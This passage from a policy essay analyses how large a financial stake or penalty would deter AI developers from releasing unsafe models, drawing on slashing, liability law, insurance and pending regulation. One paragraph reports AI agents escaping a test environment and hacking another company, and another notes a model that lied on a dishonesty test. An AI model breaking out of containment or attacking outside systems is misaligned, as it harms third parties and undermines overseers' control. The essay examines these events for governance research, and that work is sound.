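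The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on June 12, 2026, and that they were still offline when the commentary was published later that month. Anthropic's sales still grew by 47% in the following quarter. This is rough evidence that a developer can lose its best models for a time and keep most of its revenue, although the effect depends on how long the suspension lasted.

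The other event suggests the opposite. Anthropic's sales had grown by 144% in the second quarter, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. If sales had grown by 144% again, they would have been about $11 billion higher. That is a generous upper bound on the sales lost by falling behind, because few companies could sustain such growth, and price cuts and discounts accounted for about $600 million of the difference.

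### Market share and company value

A developer that releases first may keep some customers after the repaired model would have been ready, and it will keep more if switching is hard. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analyst's note, estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months but switching costs last longer. It credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with $2.5 billion of annual recurring revenue and 54% of the corporate market for AI coding.

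If those two figures describe the same market, each percentage point is worth about $46 million a year. Suppose an early release wins five points, or $230 million a year. If that advantage halves every six months, the release brings in about $170 million in total. If the customers stay for five years, it brings in $1.2 billion, or about $12 billion in a market ten times as large. Such growth is plausible, since Anthropic's quarterly sales grew twelvefold in a year. With the same profit margins as before, the developer gains between $25 million and $7 billion in profit.

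Being first can also make it cheaper to raise money. A developer that sells $50 billion of shares at a 5% higher price gives up a smaller part of the company, which saves its existing owners about $2.4 billion. This matters most to a company with large bills ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It can meet those commitments only if sales keep growing or investors keep supplying capital.

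The estimates become very large when they include the effect on company value. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion in the funding round before its listing and calculates that a reported target of $2 trillion would be about 31 times July's annualized revenue. At that multiple, permanently losing $1 billion in annual sales would reduce the company's value by about $31 billion.

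Even a temporary delay can be expensive. Suppose a three-month repair pushes back everything the company will ever earn by three months. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the company's value falls by 2.4%, which is $23 billion at the lower valuation and $47 billion at the higher one. A one-month delay costs between $8 billion and $16 billion. These are extreme cases, because repairing one model need not delay all the others. If investors expected no lasting effect, the company's value would fall by about the profit lost during the delay.

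Adding the fall in value to the lost profits would count the same money twice, since investors already include those profits in the price. The plausible gain for a company of this size therefore ranges from about $90 million (the sum of the low estimates for sales and market share) to $47 billion. Under the conduct trigger in the worked example, the required stake would be between $190 million and $96 billion. A regulator could narrow the range by examining the developer's sales forecasts for the model, but the developer writes those forecasts and would benefit from a low estimate.

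### What founders and staff stand to gain

The people who decide on a release share in any rise in the company's value. If an early release preserved 2.4% of a $2 trillion company's value, a founder with a 1% holding would be about $470 million richer than after a delay. An employee with $5 million in shares would be about $120,000 richer.

Shareholders' gains are already counted in the company's gain, but shareholders can sell their shares before anything goes wrong. The prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for existing shareholders to sell shares alongside the company.

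Anthropic's founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share that carries no right to profits, so they can accept a costly delay even if other investors object. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, so its directors do not have to choose the most profitable release date. These arrangements allow the company to delay a release, but they do not reduce the money it loses by waiting. Shareholders may still treat caution as a business risk. Morningstar, for example, advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

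### Why rivalry makes waiting expensive

A developer that delays releasing a model may lose a little or a great deal, depending on whether its rivals also wait, whereas a validator that refuses to double-sign keeps its stake whatever the other validators do.

Suppose two developers have equally unsafe models, and repairing its model before release costs each developer $1 billion in postponed profit. If one releases now while the other repairs, the first wins customers worth $4 billion. The other loses $8 billion on top of the postponed profit, because it loses customers and then struggles to pay for computers it has already ordered. The table gives one developer's result in billions of dollars, compared with what it would earn if both released now.

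| | Rival releases now | Rival repairs first |
|---|---|---|
| This developer releases now | 0 | +4 |
| This developer repairs first | −9 | −1 |
| Gain from early release | 9 | 5 |

A developer with no rival would gain only $1 billion by releasing an unsafe model early. With a rival, it would gain $5 billion even if the rival waits, because it could take the rival's customers. Under an agreement to wait, waiting would therefore cost each developer little, but each would still be tempted to break the agreement.

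Whether a penalty deters an unsafe release can depend on what each developer expects the other to do. Suppose each faces an expected penalty of $7 billion. A developer that expects the other to wait will also wait, because the penalty exceeds the $5 billion gain from releasing, but if it expects the other to release, the gain rises to $9 billion and it releases too. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes. A regulator can rule out the second by raising the expected penalty above $9 billion, or by giving each developer good evidence that the other will comply. If a rule binds only one developer, that developer still stands to gain $9 billion by releasing, which is a serious difficulty if the other operates in a country without such a rule.

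Anthropic's position seems to fit this pattern. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will slow development only if the whole industry does. In his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself.

### Developers that changed or reinterpreted their limits

Rivalry has already affected the limits that developers set for themselves. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version relies on safety roadmaps, regular risk reports, and commitments that depend more on what rivals do. The commentary *The Voluntary Brake* recounts Anthropic's argument that if a responsible developer pauses alone, less careful competitors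 set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes two people at Anthropic who gave further reasons. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that the company had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But the pressure he described is a danger for any conduct trigger, because a stake that depends on a developer's test results gives the developer a reason to want reassuring results.

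The argument about careless competitors has some force, because one developer's restraint does little to protect the public if a rival would release an equally dangerous model the next week. But the argument justifies release only if the developer is right about its rivals, and every developer can make the same argument about the others. *The Voluntary Brake* takes Anthropic's reasoning seriously and concludes from it that the company that benefits from continuing should not make the final decision on whether to stop.

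xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presents a more straightforward conflict between a limit and a release. Its framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%.

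OpenAI and Google each disputed how their own rules applied. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

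Google promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. That month it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, then that Google had carried out additional ones.

Gallagher's information comes from the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on corporate AI safety and looks for such conflicts. Even according to the group, only xAI had a measured result above a stated limit, and a high rate of lying on a test does not prove a catastrophic hazard. The cases also don't show how much money any company expected to make. They are better evidence that the limits did not hold, or became matters of interpretation, when they would have blocked a product.

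If a developer can rewrite the rule that would make it forfeit its stake, it can release the model, collect the gain and keep the stake. Validators cannot exempt themselves from slashing the day before an attack. Making the developer's rule legally binding does not fully solve this. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply. A regulator would need to write the rule itself, or at least fix the developer's own rule when the stake is posted and require approval for later changes.

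### Taking the profit out of early release

An exchange protects itself by waiting before it takes any irreversible action, which reduces the attacker's profit without increasing the stake. Staged release would similarly reduce a developer's gain from releasing an unsafe model early. The developer first offers the model to a small group of customers and extends access only after outsiders have had time to examine it.

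Suppose an early release is worth $2 billion over three months, and the rules allow the developer to serve only 5% of its customers during that time. If the gain shrinks in proportion, it falls to $100 million, and the stake needed under the conduct trigger falls from $4.1 billion to about $200 million. The limit also means fewer people could misuse the model. The developer must be able to withdraw access during this early stage, so it can't publish the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone could keep a copy.

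The analogy is weaker at the end of the wait. Once the reversion period is over, the exchange knows its payment is safe, but a dangerous model may show no sign of trouble for three months. A developer that already knows of the hazard may stay silent, so waiting helps only if independent testers use the time well.

The rule for repairs is also hard to set. If every repair restarts the three-month wait, a developer that finds a fault has a reason not to fix it. If repairs don't restart the wait, the developer can begin it with an unsafe model and replace that model at the last moment with one that nobody has examined. A shorter second wait, limited to testing what has changed, might be a reasonable compromise.

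Holding revenue in escrow would also reduce the gain. An independent agent would keep the profits from a new model for a year and hand them to the regulator if the regulator proved a breach. With a 60% chance of proof, the developer would have a 40% chance of receiving its $2 billion a year late, which is worth about $730 million today. The stake would then need to be only about $1.5 billion. Honest developers would also have to wait for their money, which would cost them about $180 million on each $2 billion unless the account paid enough interest to compensate them.

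A court could instead confiscate the profits afterwards. Confiscation alone cannot deter the developer, because the developer at worst ends up where it started. If the regulator has a 60% chance of proving the breach and a 90% chance of collecting, the developer has a 46% chance of keeping its profits. To cancel the expected gain, the court would have to add a fine of about $1.7 billion to the $2 billion it confiscated, even if the developer paid immediately.

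One great advantage of confiscation is that the regulator need not predict the gain before the release. The penalty grows with the profits, much as the insurance auction adjusts cover to the sums that exchanges put at risk. The court would still have to separate the model's profits from those of the rest of the business, and confiscation would not capture any rise in the value of shares that founders and staff had already sold. A ban on selling shares for a year or two after a major release would keep most of those gains recoverable.

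### Gains that money cannot measure

A court can confiscate the profits from an early release, but it can't undo the strategic advantage or give rivals back the months they lost. A developer that leads the field may attract the best researchers and influence the standards that governments adopt.

Much of this advantage may not require a release. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A developer that can use an unsafe model to speed up its own research gains less from releasing it early, so it is easier to set a stake large enough to deter release. But a stake tied to release has no effect on the developer's use of the dangerous model inside the company.

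A developer's choices reveal only a minimum for what it thinks a lead is worth. If it turns down $5 billion to stay ahead, the lead must be worth at least $5 billion to it, but it might have turned down $500 billion too. The security condition requires a maximum. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments can't provide one, because most of the money pays for computers and infrastructure that should earn revenue.

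There may be no stake large enough to deter a developer that believes the future depends on its winning. The regulator would then need the power to prevent the release directly, for example by requiring the developer to get approval before the model goes to customers.

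## How much a developer can be made to forfeit

For a developer that mainly wants to make money, a conduct trigger requires a stake of $190 million to $96 billion, and a harm trigger requires about twenty times as much. The largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but having that much to lose doesn't guarantee deterrence. Blockchains without slashing show that even an enormous loss can fail to deter anyone.

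### Why a shared loss is not a stake

Some blockchains rely on *token toxicity* to deter attacks and never confiscate stakes. Token toxicity is the fall in a currency's value after a successful attack, which hurts everyone who holds it. In the example with 300 validators, the 100 who double-sign would lose $100 million of their own money if the currency became worthless. But a16z crypto explains how an outsider could overcome this deterrent with a bribe that costs almost nothing.

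Suppose each validator has a stake of $1 million and would earn $40,000 by following the rules. An outsider offers every validator the same deal for double-signing. If the attack fails, the outsider pays $41,000 in place of the lost reward. If it succeeds, the outsider pays $1. Without slashing, a validator ends up with these amounts:

| No slashing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
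| Validator refuses the bribe | $1,040,000 | $0 |
| Validator accepts the bribe | $1,041,000 | $1 |

Each validator earns more by accepting in both columns, so they all accept, the attack succeeds and the outsider owes $300. The outsider needs about $4 million to make the promise believable, in case only 99 validators accept, but never has to spend it. A validator that expects the others to accept can't save the currency by refusing, so the $1 million it is about to lose doesn't affect its choice.

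Slashing changes two of the four results, the top right and the bottom left:

| With slashing | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Validator refuses the bribe | $1,040,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Validator accepts the bribe | The bribe alone | The bribe alone |

The bribes must now come to at least $100 million, the cost of an attack in the original example.

The blog post *The case against slashing?* (2024) objects that the second table leaves out token toxicity, the loss of trust in the currency that would probably follow a successful attack even if the attackers lost their stakes. If the price fell by 60%, a validator that refused a bribe would keep coins worth only $400,000. It would accept any bribe above that, so the attack would cost the outsider about $40 million. A shared loss can therefore make bribery cheaper, because honest validators have less to protect.

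In some systems an attack doesn't even cause a shared loss. In an example from a16z crypto, validators pledge a tenth of all ether to secure a separate, smaller blockchain. If they attacked the smaller blockchain, the price of ether would probably not move.

### Reputation and the share price

After an AI disaster, the developer would probably lose customers and its share price would drop. This resembles token toxicity because every shareholder bears the loss, but the bribery attack doesn't apply. A developer decides alone whether to release its model, and its shareholders avoid the loss if it refuses. To bribe it into releasing the model, an outsider would have to compensate it for the whole expected fall in its value.

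However, part of the loss would fall on every AI developer. AI Frontiers predicts that a major AI catastrophe would lead investors to mark down AI shares in general. Suppose a disaster takes 30% off the value of every AI developer and another 20% off the one responsible. A developer worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was in the funding round before its listing, would lose about $483 billion if it were responsible. If it thinks a rival would cause a similar disaster anyway, only the additional 20%, or $193 billion, depends on its own choice.

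Even that might be enough to deter it. Investors can sell on the day of the disaster, without waiting for a court to rule or collect. The worked example assumes a 10% chance of harm and a 50% chance that people blame the right developer. At those odds, the expected loss is 5% of $193 billion, or almost $10 billion. To offset a gain of $2 billion, the additional fall would need to be only about 4% of the company's value.

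The fall in value needed to deter a release is larger if the release itself protects the company's value. A three-month delay could cost the company as much as 2.4% of its value, in which case the additional fall would have to be 48%. Nobody can guarantee a fall of that size in advance, because a regulator can't set it and customers who depend on a model may stay with its developer after a scandal. The lost value doesn't go to the victims, and it overlaps with legal penalties because investors mark down a company for the fines and damages they expect it to pay.

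### The judgment-proof developer

Damages do go to victims, but only while the developer has money to pay them. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders ordinarily risk only what they have invested, so nobody has to cover damages beyond the company's assets. An injurer that can't pay the full damages is called *judgment-proof*.

Shavell worked out how this affects precautions. Let $x$ be the cost of taking care, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident, $h$ the harm and $y$ the injurer's assets. Society does best if the injurer minimizes $x + p(x)h$. But the injurer can lose no more than $y$, so if it is indifferent to risk and always liable for accidents, it minimizes

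$$x + p(x)\min(y, h)$$

Suppose a model could do $100 billion of damage. With no further safety work, the chance of this is 10%. Spending $1 billion cuts it to 4%, and spending $3 billion cuts it to 1%. The table shows the developer's total cost for each choice, which is the safety work plus the expected liability.

| Developer's assets | No further work | $1 billion of work | $3 billion of work | What it chooses |
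|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $3.1 billion | No further work |
| $20 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $1 billion of work |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion of work |

Only the richest developer makes the choice that is best for everyone. Shavell proves more generally that under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and those with more take greater care as their assets rise.

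A judgment-proof injurer may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Insurance would make the utility pay for more of the risk, but such injurers have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Shavell finds that risk-neutral injurers buy no insurance if their assets are less than the harm.

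One remedy is to exclude anyone who has too little to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that a minimum asset requirement keeps out the people who would take the least care, but also stops some poorer people from doing things whose benefits exceed the risk. The best minimum is always below the possible harm, because people whose assets fall slightly short of the harm take almost as much care as they should, and excluding them achieves little.

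In Shavell's model, a minimum asset requirement doesn't make the companies that meet it more careful. But a company could raise more capital to meet the requirement, and it would then have more to lose. For AI, a minimum of $50 billion would exclude start-ups while barely affecting the richest developers. The minimum would also need to apply continuously, because a company that has the money at release may not have it when a court gives judgment.

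### Moving assets out of reach

Companies can make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) opens with the example of New York taxis, whose accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. A taxi's most valuable asset was its medallion, a licence to operate worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that accident victims who tried to seize one often found little value left. Owners of large fleets also split their fleets into companies with two or three medallions each.

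Che and Spier illustrate the incentive with an example. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which will bring in another $200. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of damage. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and carries no interest. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victim gets the $200. If the victim had first claim instead, the victim would get all $500, and the lender would demand $333 in repayment to cover the risk.

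Putting the lender first can make the entrepreneur more careful. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20%, and the entrepreneur can lower it to 10% through effort that costs $18. With the safe loan, the entrepreneur has $200 to lose, so the effort is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss by $20. With the expensive loan, the entrepreneur has only $167 to lose, and the reduction of less than $17 doesn't cover the cost of the effort.

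If the entrepreneur borrows another $200 against the future income and spends it, an accident costs the entrepreneur nothing, so the entrepreneur has no reason to take care, and the victim gets nothing. Making the lender liable for the victim's losses would stop the extra borrowing, but it would raise the repayment to $389 and leave the entrepreneur with only $111 to lose. Che and Spier prefer to limit how much debt can rank ahead of victims' claims. In the example, the lender would come first for $300, and victims would rank ahead of any further loan.

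An AI developer could do something similar by borrowing against its data centres and paying the money out to shareholders. It could also run its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets. Evidence on how often companies do this is mixed. Che and Spier cite one study that attributes a 20% rise in the number of small companies between 1967 and 1980 to large firms handing off risky work. Another study they cite finds that oil companies brought more of their operations in-house as their liability increased.

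Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments to suppliers could reduce what victims recover, even though they don't enrich its shareholders. If the company failed, suppliers with broken contracts could compete with victims for what was left. If $100 billion remained, and suppliers claimed $300 billion and victims $100 billion on equal terms, the victims would receive $25 billion. The company's $146.6 billion in ready funds also includes available credit, which might disappear after a disaster because lenders can often refuse to lend to a borrower in trouble.

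A deposit held by someone else prevents much of this. Once a validator has locked up its stake, it can't pay the money out or lose it to another creditor. A developer's deposit would offer similar protection if the law gave the regulator or the victims first claim on it.

### What the law could take in December 2026

The AI laws now in force put very little at stake. California's SB 53 penalizes large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) for failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents or breaking their own safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of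 sales.

Legislators had considered much larger sums. A California State Assembly analysis records that they cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used for the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

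New York made a similar cut. Its RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment reduced them to $1 million and $3 million and postponed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

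The European Union can impose far larger fines. Its AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Anthropic's sales in the fourth quarter only match those in the third, its turnover for 2026 will be about $50 billion, and the most it could be fined in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them.

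The table compares these sums for Anthropic and shows the largest gain each could deter, using the worked example's odds of 49% for penalties on conduct and 2.5% for damages and penalties that depend on harm. The ARCH Act is the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

| Source of loss | Status | Most Anthropic could lose | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California penalty | In force | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million per violation |
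| New York penalty | Enforceable from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $0.5 million, then $1.5 million |
| EU fine | Enforceable since August 2026 | About $1.5 billion | About $740 million |
| Damages up to its cash, short-term investments and credit | Possible under ordinary liability law | $146.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Damages that consume the whole company | Possible under ordinary liability law | $965 billion | $24 billion |
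| ARCH Act penalty | Model bill | $5 million per violation, with no cap for attacks on critical infrastructure | $0.1 million per violation where the cap applies |

The rows for damages overlap because the company's funds are part of its value. Much of that value could be lost before a court collected anything.

The estimated gain from early release ranged from $90 million to $47 billion. California would need to prove more than 180 separate violations to deter a release that gains even $90 million. The European fine is large enough to deter a release at the low end of the range, but it is smaller than the middle estimate of the gain from sales alone, $1.1 billion. Damages could deter the $2 billion release in the worked example, but deterring a release that gains $47 billion would require a stake of about $1.9 trillion under the harm trigger.

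Under a conduct trigger, deterrence would require only $96 billion even for that gain, which Anthropic could cover on paper. For a company this rich, legislated caps limit conduct penalties much more than its assets do. A poorer developer would meet the judgment-proof problem at smaller gains. One with $2 billion in assets would ignore the harm trigger for any gain above about $50 million.

A recent dispute shows how small the penalties are. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleges OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on losing control of its models. If the state proved the allegation, OpenAI would pay at most $1 million per violation.

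In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California sued OpenAI in November under older public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

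These older laws may put more money at risk than the new AI laws do. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful to users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each affected user as a violation, 410,000 users could bring the penalties to the $4.1 billion stake that the conduct trigger required, but if it counted the release as a single violation, the penalty would be at most $10,000. Florida is also suing Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally, which could put his own money at stake.

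The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims could recover the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, so a large company might have to pay for harm done by a small company's modified version of its model. The bill would also void contracts that shift this liability onto customers.

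The bill doesn't require a developer to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, warns that a single failure could be too large for any insurer to absorb. A developer facing such a loss would be judgment-proof under the bill too.

No federal law yet makes developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes, and federal legislation could reduce what they stand to lose. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework that would replace state laws on frontier AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the framework depends on liability for severe harm to give its other duties consequences, but the blueprint includes such liability only as a general principle. Khan also warns that Congress might displace the state laws before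 the federal system can function. Developers would face neither state nor federal penalties during that gap.

### What compulsory insurance adds

If a developer can't pay for all the harm it might do, the law could require it to insure against the rest. Shavell's later paper gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the person pays a premium of $5,000, and so has more reason to consider whether the activity is worth the risk.

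Insurance also gives the person more incentive to take care if the insurer observes precautions and adjusts the premium. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. If the insurer can't observe precautions, insurance weakens the incentive to take care. The premium weakens it further, because a person who has spent $10,000 of a $100,000 fortune on insurance has only $90,000 left to lose.

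The same reasoning applies to a developer with $10 billion of assets whose model might lead to $50 billion in damages. Suppose the law requires $40 billion of cover. If we ignore the delay, the worked example gives a 4% chance that the developer has to pay if it releases the unsafe model and a 0.4% chance if it repairs the model first. The table shows how much the developer expects to save by repairing the model.

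| | Lower premium | Lower expected loss of its own assets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | $360 million | $360 million |
| Insurer knows whether the model is safe | $1.44 billion | About $360 million | About $1.8 billion |
| Insurer can't tell | $0 | At most $360 million | At most $360 million |

Victims could receive the insurer's $40 billion in both insured cases, but the developer doesn't forfeit that money. The developer's incentive comes from the difference in premiums and any part of the loss it still pays. If the insurer covered all $50 billion and couldn't tell safe models from unsafe ones, the developer would have no financial reason to make the repair.

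A developer that knows its model is unsafe has already seen the evidence the insurer needs, and stands to gain $1.44 billion by hiding it. Audits help in proportion to how often they find the hazard. If an audit had a 50% chance of finding it, withholding the model would save an expected $720 million in premium, and the total incentive to withhold it would be about $1.1 billion. That would still be too little to prevent a release worth $2 billion.

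Exclusions restore some of the incentive that insurance removes. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and an insurer might also refuse to pay if a developer had concealed test results. The developer's $10 billion would then be at risk, but its victims would lose the $40 billion of cover. A better rule might require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover what it could from the developer.

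Compulsory insurance could have its strongest effect if developers needed separate cover for each new model, because insurers worried by the evidence about a model could then block its release by refusing to cover it. At present, the requirement would probably block safe models too. AI Frontiers reported in January 2026 that the market couldn't provide liability insurance for extreme AI catastrophes, because insurers have no past losses to base prices on and the losses from a single disaster could exceed any one insurer's capital.

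### Catastrophe bonds and whose money they put at risk

AI Frontiers proposes raising the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. The estimate of how much this could raise starts from what developers might pay. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, investors would receive $50 million. AI Frontiers assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top of it, so

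$$\text{annual payment} = 2\% + (4\text{ to }6) \times 2\% = 10\%\text{ to }14\%$$

Dividing $50 million by these rates gives about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. According to AI Frontiers, this is a starting point, and the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Even the upper starting figure, $500 million, is half the property damage that would count as a catastrophe under the ARCH Act. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, so $500 million would cover 0.4% of the damage from a comparable disaster.

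The collateral is the investors' money, and in a disaster it would help pay claims that the developer might otherwise face. The developer's own incentive comes from the annual payment, which under the AI Frontiers proposal would vary with an independent index of each developer's safety practices.

That incentive would be small at first. Suppose a poor safety rating doubled a developer's payment from $10 million to $20 million a year. The additional $10 million would not deter a release worth even $90 million. If the market grew to between $3 billion and $5 billion, the same five developers would each pay about $60 million to $140 million a year, and doubling that payment might deter the least valuable releases. But the index would have to reflect the hazard before the release, and a general rating of a developer's practices could miss a fault in one new model.

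The bonds could still inform regulators. As AI Frontiers points out, if investors refused to buy them at plausible prices, regulators would have reason to think they had underestimated the risk. Investors who expected a disaster to drive down AI shares could hedge by betting against technology companies, so they might accept a lower return for taking on the risk.

Regulators could give each developer a real stake by requiring it to buy part of its own bond and absorb the first losses. A developer that held the first $100 million would lose all of it before outside investors lost anything. The bond's terms would determine what triggers a payout, which could be a court judgment or an event that anyone can measure.

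### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a larger source of money. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The proposal is modeled on the state funds through which American insurers pay the claims of failed insurers.

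Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets would gain $2 billion from releasing a model, with a 4% chance that it will owe $100 billion in damages. It can lose no more than its assets, so under ordinary liability it expects to lose $800 million and releases the model. Under Friedman's rule, four equally risky rivals would share the remaining $80 billion, at $20 billion each. The first developer would still expect to lose $800 million, and so would each rival.

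Friedman hopes the rivals would intervene, since together they expect to lose $3.2 billion and would be better off paying the developer $2 billion to repair its model. No single rival has enough at stake to pay that much, so they would need to cooperate, and they would first have to find out that the model was unsafe. Paying for repairs could also encourage developers to threaten unsafe releases. Friedman suggests more practical arrangements, including agreements on safety standards and outside audits, shared tools for controlling models, and a mutual insurance fund like those that large American law firms run. An exemption from competition law would remove doubts about whether rivals may cooperate in this way.

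The proposal resembles token toxicity in that careful firms lose money when a careless one causes a disaster. The comparison is imperfect because a handful of companies can watch one another more easily than thousands of anonymous validators can, and because the company at fault pays first. But having to pay a share of the damages for a rival's disaster gives a developer little reason to repair its own model. The share would be based on the developer's computing power and revenue, which reflect its size more than its care, so it would owe the same amount whether or not it had fixed a known hazard. Paying $20 billion for a rival's disaster would also leave it with $20 billion less to lose if it caused one itself.

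Friedman considers whether a developer will take greater risks if its rivals are going to pay. Requiring the developer to exhaust its own assets first largely prevents this. But Friedman would allow exceptions, for example for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, whose collapse might leave everyone worse off. The company at fault would then keep some of its assets while its rivals paid, although it might have to repay the rivals over time. Such an exception could weaken deterrence considerably, because any leading developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough.

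The rivals' money also becomes available only after a court holds the first developer liable. Friedman accepts that if courts rarely do so, the rivals will have little reason to watch what that developer releases.

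## Proving who caused the harm and what the developer knew

Whether the developer, an insurer or a group of rivals pays, damages deter a developer only if someone can prove that its model caused the harm. In the worked example, the chance of proving this was 50%. A penalty for conduct doesn't require proof of causation, but it does require other evidence, often of what the developer knew. Double-signing in proof-of-stake raises neither problem, because the offence leaves complete evidence.

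### Why double-signing is easy to prove

Two contradictory votes signed with the same key identify the validator and settle nearly everything else lawyers would argue about in court. Nobody has to show that the validator meant to cheat or that anyone lost money. People who weren't watching at the time can check the evidence years later.

The signatures identify a key, though, not the person who used it. A validator can therefore lose stake when a thief uses its key, as well as through its own mistakes. Honest validators can mostly prevent this by looking after their keys, which makes the penalty less harsh.

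Many other faults leave no such evidence. The EIGEN token whitepaper from Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenLayer, sorts faults into three classes according to who can establish them. The last column of this table adds comparable faults by AI developers.

| Who can establish the fault | Examples from the whitepaper | Comparable AI faults |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a computer, by calculation | Double-signing; certifying the wrong output of a program | Releasing a version that an auditor's signed report rejects |
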